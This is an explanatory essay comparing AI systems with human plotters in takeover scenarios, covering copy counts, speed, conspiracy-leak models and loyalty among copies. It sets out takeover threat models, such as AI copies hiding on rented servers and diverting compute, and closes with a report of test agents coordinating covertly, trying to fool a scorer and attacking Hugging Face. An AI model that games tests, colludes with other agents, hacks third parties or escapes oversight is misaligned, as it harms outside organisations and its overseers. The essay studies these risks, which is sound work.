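# How advanced AI differs from human actors in catastrophic-risk scenarios

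## The comparison and the limits on human plotters

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over governments and military force against the will of the people in charge. Human-driven risk, which is older, is the chance that people pursuing their own ends cause a catastrophe, for example through a coup, a war or a terrorist attack. People have made such attempts throughout recorded history, and a fairly stable set of limits has held most of them back. Plotters are few and need help, their helpers can reveal the plan, and any of them can die. One way to think about AI takeover is to imagine an AI system and a group of people each trying to seize power, and ask which of these limits would apply to both and what would differ.

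The supposition sets aside whether an AI system would have the motive, because someone can think that unlikely and still want to know what would follow if it did. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and researchers disagree about how likely misalignment is to end in a grab for power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, lists three conditions for loss of control: AI systems need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A comparison with human plotters bears on capability and opportunity. Evidence on loss of control as a whole is still of limited quality. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties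 such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". That label describes the strength and direction of the evidence, which came from models available up to mid-2025, and is not a probability.

### What an AI system is

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and whenever its output misses the target, an algorithm rather than a person adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first stage of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, partly through reinforcement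 learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises the rest.

Training produces a file called "the weights", and anyone who has it and suitable chips can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can run from the same weights at once. Developers use training compute once, to make the model, while inference compute is needed for as long as a copy runs. Inference compute has come to matter more since developers began to build "reasoning systems", models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. An actor with spare chips can therefore run more copies or let each copy work longer on a hard problem.

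A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs, such as text. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes and a command line. The model produces a command, the surrounding software carries it out and feeds back the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends. How much an agent can affect depends on the accounts, machines and permissions it can access.

Training can also produce misalignment that nobody intended. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a wrong goal that fitted the training data. A faulty training target can also cause misalignment. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers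 were right, but the answers were not right more often.

### What holds people back

Human thinking speed is limited, and money cannot raise the limit. The researchers Zheng and Meister surveyed tasks from typing to memory and concluded that the information that changes the outcome typically flows at about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can remove each second. A typist's rate is the number of characters per second multiplied by the information in each one. English is so predictable that each character carries roughly one bit, so ten characters a second makes about ten bits per second. The force of the keystrokes does not count because it does not change the text. Other researchers contest the 10-bit figure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives somewhat higher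 rates for language, at about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading, above which comprehension suffers. These numbers do not convert neatly into a speed for an AI model, but they do show that a human planner takes in reports and issues orders at a low rate.

Skilled people also take a long time to produce. Sotala (2012) writes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a person needs nine months of gestation and then close to two or even three decades, depending on the work, before they can work productively. He puts the cost of raising a child in the United States at between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A conspiracy that needs a hundred more engineers therefore has to persuade, hire or coerce existing ones.

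That need for other people may be the most important limit. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) notes in its summary that even dictators rely on others, since military force takes personnel and government takes civil servants. These people have interests of their own. Sotala draws here on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1965 why large groups of self-interested people struggle to reach even a goal they share. If everyone will benefit from the result and one person's effort hardly changes the odds, each person does best by leaving the work to others. Revolutions fit this pattern because people who want the regime gone benefit from its fall whether or not they took part.

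Having a body also limits human plotters. A person has to be in a physical place, where police can watch or arrest them, and has only one life. The table compares each of these limits with its counterpart for AI and lists what would still constrain an AI system.

| Limit on people | Counterpart for AI | What still constrains AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed fixed by the brain | Speed depends on chips and software | Physical steps take as long as they take |
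| Decades of upbringing and schooling | One training run, then copying a file | Training a leading model is slow and expensive |
| Few hands | Many copies from the same weights | Every running copy needs chips |
| Accomplices with their own interests | Copies of one model | Identical weights do not guarantee loyalty |
| Physical presence | Action through networks | Physical work needs people or robots |
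| Mortality | The weights outlast any single copy | People can shut down or destroy servers |

### From a list of advantages to an argument about takeover

The middle column goes back to a 2012 paper by Sotala, then a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper was about "digital minds", which included both artificial intelligence and "uploads" (hypothetical human minds transferred into software). Sotala sorted their possible advantages into four categories.

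The first is hardware. A mind that ran only 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than an extra month every year. But chips have lately improved by doing more things at once, which does not always make a task run faster. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which a task runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast if a fraction *f* of it can be split among *n* processors. If nine tenths of the work can be split, a thousand processors make the task run just under ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still has to run in sequence. The extra processors might instead let a mind follow more trains of thought at once.

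His second category is self-improvement. A digital mind might rewrite its own algorithms, add new faculties for special tasks, or remove boredom and fatigue from its motivation. To show the gains possible from better algorithms, Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance rose by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. He also warns that a mind that edits its own motives may end up "wireheaded", with changes that make its goals seem achieved when they are not.

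Sotala's third category, co-operation, is the most directly relevant to the problems human plotters face. It includes copying, the sharing of skills between minds, clearer communication, and the possibility of minds without self-interest, which could accept deletion as long as other copies carried on. The fourth category, human handicaps, covers biases in human reasoning, including a tendency to predict that non-human minds will behave like people.

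Sotala is cautious about how much of this would come true. Many of the advantages need plentiful hardware, and many assume that digital minds are easy to understand and modify. The second assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2012. He pictured a system that could read its own design documents, but a current model is a large set of numbers produced by training, and even its developers poorly understand how it works. This makes it hard for a model to improve by modifying itself directly, so research that leads to a better successor is the more likely route. The argument about copying holds up much better, since copying a model requires only its file and the chips to run it.

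Sotala also takes up an objection from Bach, who argued in 2010 that corporations, governments and churches are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would add to the power of organisations without changing its nature. Sotala answers that organisations can add people but cannot make them think faster, that they lose efficiency as they grow, and that smaller groups inside them can hijack their goals. This answer seems right as far as it goes, but the objection does correct the comparison, because a serious human attempt at power is usually the work of an army, a party or a state. Such bodies have already overcome some of the limits in the table, since they have many people and survive the death of a leader. Their members still think slowly, need long schooling and have divided loyalties, so an AI system would differ most from its strongest human competitors in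 these respects.

How much does a list of advantages prove? The philosopher John Danaher asked this in a commentary on Sotala's paper for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He gave the underlying claim a name, the Decisive Advantage Thesis, and traced its part in two larger arguments. One concerns the intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that design better AI systems. It needs machines to be better than people at that particular work. The other he called the doomsday argument, which runs as follows:

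1. If something vastly more powerful than humanity has goals that contradict humanity's own, doom for humanity is likely to follow.
2. Any AI that surpasses human intelligence is likely to be vastly more powerful than humanity.
3. Any such AI is likely to have goals of that contrary kind.
4. So if such AI arrives, doom is likely.

Sotala's categories support the second premise but do not address the third. Even for the second, Danaher found the link "a little sketchy", because the advantages have to be of a kind that leads to an explosion or to doom. He thought the doomsday argument was stronger than the explosion argument. He also doubted that AI systems would co-operate perfectly, since some capacity for self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine, and even ants in a colony do not co-operate perfectly. His point about the kind of advantage is a good test for everything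 in the table. Being faster or more numerous matters only if one can trace a path from it to control over governments and armed forces.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could defeat humanity without "cognitive superpowers" far beyond the human range. Earlier writers, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had stressed such powers. Karnofsky imagined AI systems that could do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and assumed that for some reason they coordinated to overthrow humanity. By his estimate, the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. He compared them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, whose lack of bodies on Earth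 would reassure few people.

Karnofsky answered the obvious objections. He argued that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies and operate robots or military equipment remotely. He granted that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off servers, but he expected a large population of them to find some property and machines safe from shutdown, perhaps with human allies as the nominal owners. He also thought that a balance of power among many companies and governments with their own AI would not help, because the outcome would depend on the total resources of AI systems against those of humans. This last reply rests entirely on his starting assumption that AI systems would act together against humans. If systems held by different companies and governments fail to coordinate, or some of them side with people, their total resources are the wrong measure. His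 essay shows that AI systems could be dangerous without superhuman intelligence, but not that their numbers alone would be enough.

Karnofsky thanks Carl Shulman for discussion of the essay, and Sotala cites Shulman's earlier work on copyable minds several times, so these writers are not independent sources. Shulman gave his own estimate of the likelihood of a forcible takeover in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said that he might have put it at 10% in the 2000s, when he expected much more time to prepare, and that now, "depending on the day", he might say one in four or one in five. This is a personal judgement, with no model behind it that others could check. It covers the whole chain of events, in which AI systems come to have hostile motives, people fail to notice and correct them, and an attempt succeeds. His numbers therefore imply that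 the chance of success given an attempt is at least as high.

Patel was surprised that the figure was not higher. Shulman replied in part that AI conspirators would face a harder task than the people behind any human coup or revolution had, because they would have to keep performing well on whatever people chose to check. When Patel asked what makes takeover easier for AI, Shulman said that the systems would be very smart, that they run on computers, where security is far worse than physical security, and that they might gain power through an intelligence explosion.

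He ended his answer by saying that some things make the situation much worse, and others "give us extraordinary new capabilities that didn't apply in the human case". "Us" most naturally means people, since he had just described what people can do to an AI system but could never do to a human rebel, like building detectors that read signs of lying from inside its network. Out of context, the remark could be read as describing a fourth advantage for AI, such as the ability to design new weapons. A fair comparison has to count both the new capabilities that AI systems might use against people and those that people hold over AI.

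## How many copies can run, and how fast

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a single division. A developer that has just trained a model still has the chips that did the training, and can now use them to run it. Suppose training took *C* operations (additions and multiplications) and one running copy uses *r* operations per second. The calculation that went into training would then keep one copy going for *C*/*r* seconds. With about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, this gives

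copy-years = *C* / (*r* × 3.15 × 10^7),

where one copy-year is one copy running day and night for a year.

### Where "several hundred million" comes from

In the footnotes to his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He adapted both numbers from "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing power it would take to train and run an AI system able to transform the economy. He says his training figure is about ten times the report's central estimate of what will be available in 2036, and his running figure is about a tenth of its central estimate. Both choices raise the total. The report's central estimates would give 10^29/10^15 = 10^14 seconds, or about 3 million years.

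Karnofsky nevertheless writes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would strengthen his point. This is consistent, because on those assumptions human-level AI arrives later and after a larger training run, which leaves more chips to run it on. The more compute human-level AI takes to train, relative to the compute needed to run it, the more copies can run on the first day. If someone finds a way to train it with far less compute, the first population will be much smaller.

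Karnofsky's figure of 10^30 operations for a training run is high for 2030 but not absurd for 2036. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, found that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations will likely be feasible by the end of the decade. If each copy takes as much compute to run as Karnofsky assumes, the compute for a training run of that size could run about 60 million copies for a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing.

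Karnofsky says his several hundred million AI copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The military comparison is the weakest, because much of soldiers' work is physical and his AI systems can only do what a person could do remotely from a computer.

### The same sum with present-day numbers

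Current models read and produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English text averages about 1.33 tokens per word. To produce each token, a model performs about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The active parameters are the weights the model uses for that token, which in many models are only some of the total.

The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated for any model as of September 2025 used 5 × 10^26 operations. If a model trained with that much compute has 10^11 active parameters and each copy produces 100 tokens per second, one copy uses 2 × 10^11 × 100 = 2 × 10^13 operations per second. The same amount of compute as the training run could then run one copy for 2.5 × 10^13 seconds, or about 800,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's example has about 400 times as many copies because his training run is 2,000 times larger,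 although each copy uses five times as much compute.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|
| None | 800,000 |
| 5 × 10^10 active parameters | 1.6 million |
| 3 × 10^11 active parameters | 260,000 |
| 10 tokens per second | 8 million |
| Ten times the training compute, same model size | 8 million |
| Chips do a quarter as much useful work per second as in training | 200,000 |

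Running the copies at 10 tokens per second instead of 100 allows ten times as many to run at once, but the total output is still 2.5 × 10^15 tokens. The year is only a convenient unit. If the training run lasted three months, the same chips could run 3.2 million copies for three months, which is still 800,000 copy-years.

The assumed model may be too small for its training run. In pre-training, a developer spends roughly six operations per parameter on each token of data, three times the cost of running the model, because the algorithm also has to work out how to adjust the weights. By this rule the example needs about 800 trillion tokens of data. A developer with less data than that would probably train a larger model, and each copy would then cost more to run. (Reinforcement learning complicates the rule, because the model there also generates its own practice attempts.)

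A shortage of training data also affects forecasts. In *What will GPT-2030 look like*, Steinhardt (2023) estimated that the compute needed to train a leading model in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of work at human speed (range 400,000 to 10 million). The same method gave about 3,400 years for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He noted that Cotra's estimates were larger, and guessed that this was mainly because of how he himself had modelled natural text running out.

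One can also start from the chips a company uses to serve its customers, as Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) did. It estimated that OpenAI's computing for running models was equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT users exchange, gave about 20 trillion, and combining the two gave 19 trillion.

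Converting tokens into workers is harder. If a person thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours, that is about 240,000 tokens a day, and OpenAI could run 80 million "digital workers". But a model's token may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI settled on about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that the models could already do. Dividing the same computing power by an estimate for the human brain, 10^15 operations per second, gives about 100,000 workers. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as one worker, which more accurate chip data would not resolve.

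### Memory and long tasks

Memory is often scarcer than arithmetic, which these calculations treat as the limit. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch weights from its memory, and it can calculate much faster than it can fetch. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that the leading Nvidia chips could do hundreds of trillions of operations per second but had only 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with 80 terabytes of weights would need a thousand of the 80-gigabyte chips just to hold them.

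The same thousand chips can run many copies at once. Once the weights are in memory, the chips can fetch each one and apply it to the next token of many copies at the same time. The first copy is therefore very expensive, but the next few hundred add little cost, an economy of scale described in the LessWrong post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI*. This makes a very large model much better suited to an actor with a data centre than to one with a single gaming computer, even though a few cheap hard disks could store the file.

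Each copy also needs some memory of its own. A model stores intermediate results for all the text it has already processed, so that it does not have to recalculate them for every new token. Suppose a group of chips has 240 gigabytes left after loading the weights. That is enough for 240 copies if each stores one gigabyte of results, but only 12 if each is deep into a long task and stores 20 gigabytes. The chips also have to fetch these results for every new token, and copies working on different texts cannot share them as they share weights. Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, typically limits generation with long contexts, and it assumed that chips running models achieve only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. A plot would presumably involve long tasks, so probably far fewer copies could work on one than could answer short questions.

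Developers can get around some of this by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Shulman granted that a distilled model loses some abilities, but pointed out that a model for controlling military equipment does not need most of what a general model knows. A few copies of a large model could plan while many copies of smaller models carry out narrow tasks.

The number of copies could also grow after the first day. Karnofsky expected AI systems to earn money and rent more hardware, which could take the population into the billions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top labs, so there is hardware to rent, though the labs' share may rise a lot within a few years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) reports that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen about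 13-fold per year since 2023. If that continued for one more year, the budget that runs 800,000 copies could run about ten million of the same quality.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. According to *Counting AGIs*, a post that reviews ways to estimate how many AGIs could run, a hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. The US had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. But if each AGI needs a great deal of computing power, the first ones might be so few that little changes. Epoch AI (2026) reported in October that the current expansion of computing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, though an agent in this sense need not be able to do a whole job.

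### One training run for all copies

A developer can run many copies of a model after training it once, so adding a hundredth AI engineer requires only the chips to run it. If the developer later trains one copy further until it is very good at finding flaws in software, for example, loading the new weights gives every other copy the same skill.

Copies can also learn in parallel. Steinhardt, who credits the argument to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, describes many copies doing different tasks while an algorithm calculates from each copy's experience how the weights should change. A central server would then average the changes and apply the result to every copy. People cannot do this, because they have to pass on what they learn through speech, writing or practice. Steinhardt estimated that a million copies could learn at human speed at once, gaining about 2,500 years of experience per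 day. He arrived at the million separately from the size of future training runs and from the number of people who might use such a model at the same time.

*How much is 1.8 million years of work* notes that shared learning is not really a separate advantage, because its rate follows from the number of copies and the speed of each. Averaging helps less and less once the number of examples per update passes a certain point, though Steinhardt expected that point to be high enough for a million copies. Copies that all do similar things will also learn much the same lessons. More importantly, a copy does not change its own weights merely by running. Someone has to collect the experience, carry out the training and distribute the result, and today the developer does this. AI systems that wanted to learn this way for their own ends would need control over the training process. Otherwise they would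 have to pass notes to each other, which is slower but still much faster than human schooling.

### How fast one copy can work

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes what he calls powerful AI. He expects that the hardware used to train such a model could run "millions of instances" of it, and that each could take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of copies fits the arithmetic above, which gave 800,000 for a year or 3.2 million for three months. Elsewhere in the essay he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, but he uses that number as an illustration. His speeds are also loose, since in one sentence he writes both that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people and that this country could take ten cognitive actions for each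 human one.

In April 2023, Steinhardt found that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced about 370 words per minute, almost exactly his estimate for human thought, and that the smaller GPT-3.5 produced 1,200. The speed of 100 tokens per second in the example above is about 12 times the human rate, which is near the bottom of Amodei's range.

The same model can run at different speeds. According to a comment thread on *What will GPT-2030 look like*, one later version of GPT-4 ran at about 3,000 tokens per minute shortly after release but only about 1,200 later on. More users sharing the same chips could explain the drop, although there could be other reasons. Gwern, in *LLMs can be faster*, argues that no law of nature limits LLMs to the speed of human thought, and compares what might be possible to a virtual-reality headset, which draws a new scene every 10 milliseconds.

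However, running copies faster reduces how many can run at once. Steinhardt describes a way to split a model's calculations across more chips that replaces *k*^3 copies with one that runs *k*^2 times as fast. With *k* = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, so the total amount of work falls to a fifth. In his forecast for 2030, the developer could run 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed, each doing a year of human work in 2.4 months. At *k* = 5, the same chips could instead run 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed, each doing a year of human work in about three days. (Steinhardt gives 360,000 copies for the faster option, but that is the number of years of human work these copies would do in 2.4 months.) The faster option could be worth the lost work to someone in a race against the authorities.

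Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* confirms that doubling the cost per token quadruples the speed, but only if latency is ignored. Chips that share the work on one token have to exchange intermediate results, and even the smallest message takes some time to arrive. Past a certain point, adding chips means more waiting for messages. Amodei's figures for the number of copies and their speed therefore can't simply be multiplied. Running millions of copies at 10 times human speed and at 100 times human speed would require very different amounts of hardware, and the higher speed may not be possible with current networks.

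Token rates can overstate how quickly a model finishes work. At 100 tokens per second, the 100,000 to one million tokens that GPT-5 needed for an hour of human software work would take between 17 minutes and almost 3 hours. A twelvefold advantage in raw speed thus shrinks to less than fourfold, or disappears. Newer models may need fewer tokens, but they have sped up people's work by much less than their token rates suggest. *My picture of the present in AI*, from 2026, puts the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

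Amodei cautions that the response time of the physical world or of other software may hold a fast model back. By Amdahl's law, if half of a plan's time is spent waiting for deliveries, laboratory results or people's replies, even infinitely fast thinking will only make the plan twice as fast.

### The Bun port

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, described using copies of Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI*, he divided the work into four parts and assigned 16 copies to each. These 64 copies translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and every change went through two reviews for faults. At first, none of the new code would compile into a working program. The copies then fixed about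 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.

The port took 11 days. Unless the stages overlapped, translating the code and fixing compiler errors took only two and a half of them, so even if the copies had done that work instantly, more than eight days of other work would have remained. Sumner had also told the copies not to use Rust's build tool or any other slow command while they translated, which illustrates Amodei's point about software. In the post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner writes that for most of the 11 days he read the outputs for problems and had Claude change the process when something went wrong.

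Still, this is a large gain. Anthropic writes in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that such projects used to take several years. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it employs Sumner and sells Claude Code, its programming tool. But the result was put to use. Willison found the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

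The task was close to ideal for many fast copies, though. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, the code came in files that different copies could work on separately, and a test suite with a million checks revealed mistakes. Steinhardt had predicted in 2023 that AI would have the most effect on work like this, which suits the model's skills, needs no slow experiments, and either splits into reliable steps or has automatic feedback. Some parts of a takeover would be similar. An AI system can search software for flaws in parallel and often test at once whether an attack works. But nobody can repeatedly test whether an army will obey a new government, and a failed attempt would alert the people it was meant to surprise.

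### Does a takeover need so many?

The case for AI takeover probably doesn't need hundreds of millions of copies. A company that suddenly had that many new employees would have to find suitable work for them, divide it up, and stop them from getting in each other's way, and many of their ideas would still depend on factories, trials and regulators. Other copies could do some of the managing, but the millionth copy would still add far less than the first, as it would in research, where additional workers bring diminishing returns. A coup could make even less use of so many copies than a company could, because remote workers cannot occupy a parliament or an airport by themselves.

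In an appendix to his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky asks what would happen if people deliberately kept human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power, a situation he describes with Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI system might break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and start making money. The allies could then rent more servers for it, and outsiders might see only an ordinary firm that trades on financial markets. Each step is open to question, above all the unauthorised copying at the start. The scenario also still ends with a huge number of copies, so it shows at most that people would not have to build the large population themselves.

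A better reply is that human plotters are usually short of skilled people they can trust, not of people in general. One percent of the 800,000 copies in the example is 8,000, which is surely more analysts, programmers and planners than most conspirators could bring into a secret, provided the copies would cooperate. The copies run on the chips of a company that expects them to do its work, so they would have to divert computing capacity to plot. But diverting one percent of a data centre's capacity is easier to hide than diverting all of it. A limit on the total number of copies offers little protection if a few thousand are enough for a takeover. If it would take hundreds of millions, people would have time to notice that something was wrong while they built the data centres to run them.

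## Accomplices, loyalty and secrecy

Each person a plotter recruits is another person who might reveal the plot or refuse to carry it out. In 1605 thirteen Englishmen planned to blow up Parliament with the king inside, but searchers found the gunpowder after someone sent one of the lords an anonymous letter warning him to stay away. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

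### How fast a secret leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put the risk of talking into a formula. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet. His model assumes that conspirators mostly try to protect the secret, that one leak by any of them ends the conspiracy, and that leaks are independent of each other. If *p* is the chance that one person leaks in a given year and *N* is the number of people who know, the chance that at least one of them leaks in that year is

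*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Grimes treats *φ* as a yearly rate, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*φt*).

Grimes estimated *p*, the chance per year that any one person leaks the secret, from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users (up to 30,000 people, six years), the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people, 25 years), and faulty forensic work at the FBI (500 people, six years). He assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least one half by the time each secret was exposed. This gives about 4 leaks per million people per year for the first two cases and about 245 for the FBI. He used the lowest value, 4.09 × 10^−6, as the best case for conspirators.

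The formula works only while *N* stays constant. The original paper also applied it to groups that shrink as their members die, and in one example the chance of exposure rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. It should not fall, because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces *φt* with the integral of *φ* over time, so the calculated chance can only rise. Results for constant *N* stay the same.

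The corrected formula still caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63%, even if a billion people know, because *φ* is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If leaks are independent, the formula should be 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). This raises the first-year chance from about 17% to 18% for 50,000 people, but from 62% to 98% for a million. The table uses Grimes's version with *p* = 4 × 10^−6.

| People who know | Exposed within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 16 years |
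|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| 50,000 | 17% | 60% | 94% |

The last row matches the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, whose staff Shulman put at 50,000 in his interview with Patel. In 1973, a year after signing the treaty banning such weapons, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the work. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and was the first senior insider to reveal the programme's scale to the West. Under the model, a secret shared by 50,000 people had about a 1 in 18 chance of lasting those 16 years.

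The gap is smaller if fewer people could have exposed the programme. It grew over time, and many of its workers knew only their own part. If 25,000 people on average knew enough to expose it, the chance of the secret lasting 16 years rises to 22%. The programme was also only partly secret, since Western officials had suspected a weapons plant ever since a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which the Soviet government blamed on tainted meat. The model, however, covers only leaks by insiders. Still, estimating *p* from the Soviet programme in the way Grimes did for his three cases gives about 0.9 per million, less than a quarter of his best case for conspirators. A police state that punishes people who talk and rarely lets them travel can apparently keep a large secret for a long time.

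The Gunpowder Plot of 1605 leaked, although at Grimes's rate, thirteen people keeping a secret for 18 months should have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak. No single value of *p* fits both plotters who might want to save a friend's life and clerks who file papers about a programme they barely understand.

The evidence behind *p* is thin too. All three of Grimes's cases are conspiracies that failed, which pushes *p* up, and nobody knows how many succeeded. This is one reason why the philosophical critique *Do conspiracies tend to fail?* calls the study "seriously flawed in multiple ways". Grimes also counted whole organisations as conspirators, which pushes *p* down. And a single leak is often not enough to expose a conspiracy. Between 1992 and 1997, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about its forensic work, and they ignored them. The model's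 most useful lesson is that the risk of exposure grows with both the number of people and the number of years, but this lesson depends on people leaking independently of one another. Grimes kept that assumption when he restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

### Why copies break the model

People decide more or less independently whether to leak a plan, because they have different consciences, debts, grudges and friends. Copies of one AI model have the same weights. Suppose a plotter approaches 8,000 helpers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the plan. If the helpers are people who decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 3,000. If they are copies that all respond identically, either all of them report it or none do, so the chance that none do is 99.9%, the same as for a single helper.

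Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. Each works on a different task and reads different text, and models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can respond differently even to the same request. Copies are equally inclined to report a plot, but each acts on that inclination separately. If each copy reports the plot once in 1,000 conversations, 8,000 copies will expose it almost as surely as 8,000 people would. Sharing weights therefore protects a conspiracy only if the inclination to report is very close to zero. One round of training could make it that low in every copy, by accident or on purpose, while a human conspiracy of that size could not achieve such uniformity.

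The same uniformity helps investigators. Police who arrest a human conspirator may get names from him, but they do not learn how his neighbours would behave under pressure. Anyone who catches a misbehaving copy and has its weights can run the model thousands of times in staged situations and measure how often it repeats the misbehaviour. They can also withdraw every copy they control at once, which a government could never do with a suspect regiment.

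Whether copies would in fact act together was mostly a matter of speculation until the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of its models' hacking skills. The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had the right to remove confidential material from their report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on the same day, along with a longer technical report.

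In the ExploitGym test, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but some, usually those with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave each other messages in a software service they all used. On 8 July, an agent that could not solve its task posted a request for help there. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

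The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

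When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. So most of the 500 or so board users who stayed out were probably inactive at the time, rather than refusing to join.

The agents' written reasoning suggests why so many joined. METR had AI tools label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one label allowed. The tools labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following another agent's order, and 21 as helping peers. METR did not have time to check the labels closely. If they are roughly right, a common interest explains more of the attack than loyalty does. The agents had similar problems, and one general trick would have solved them all.

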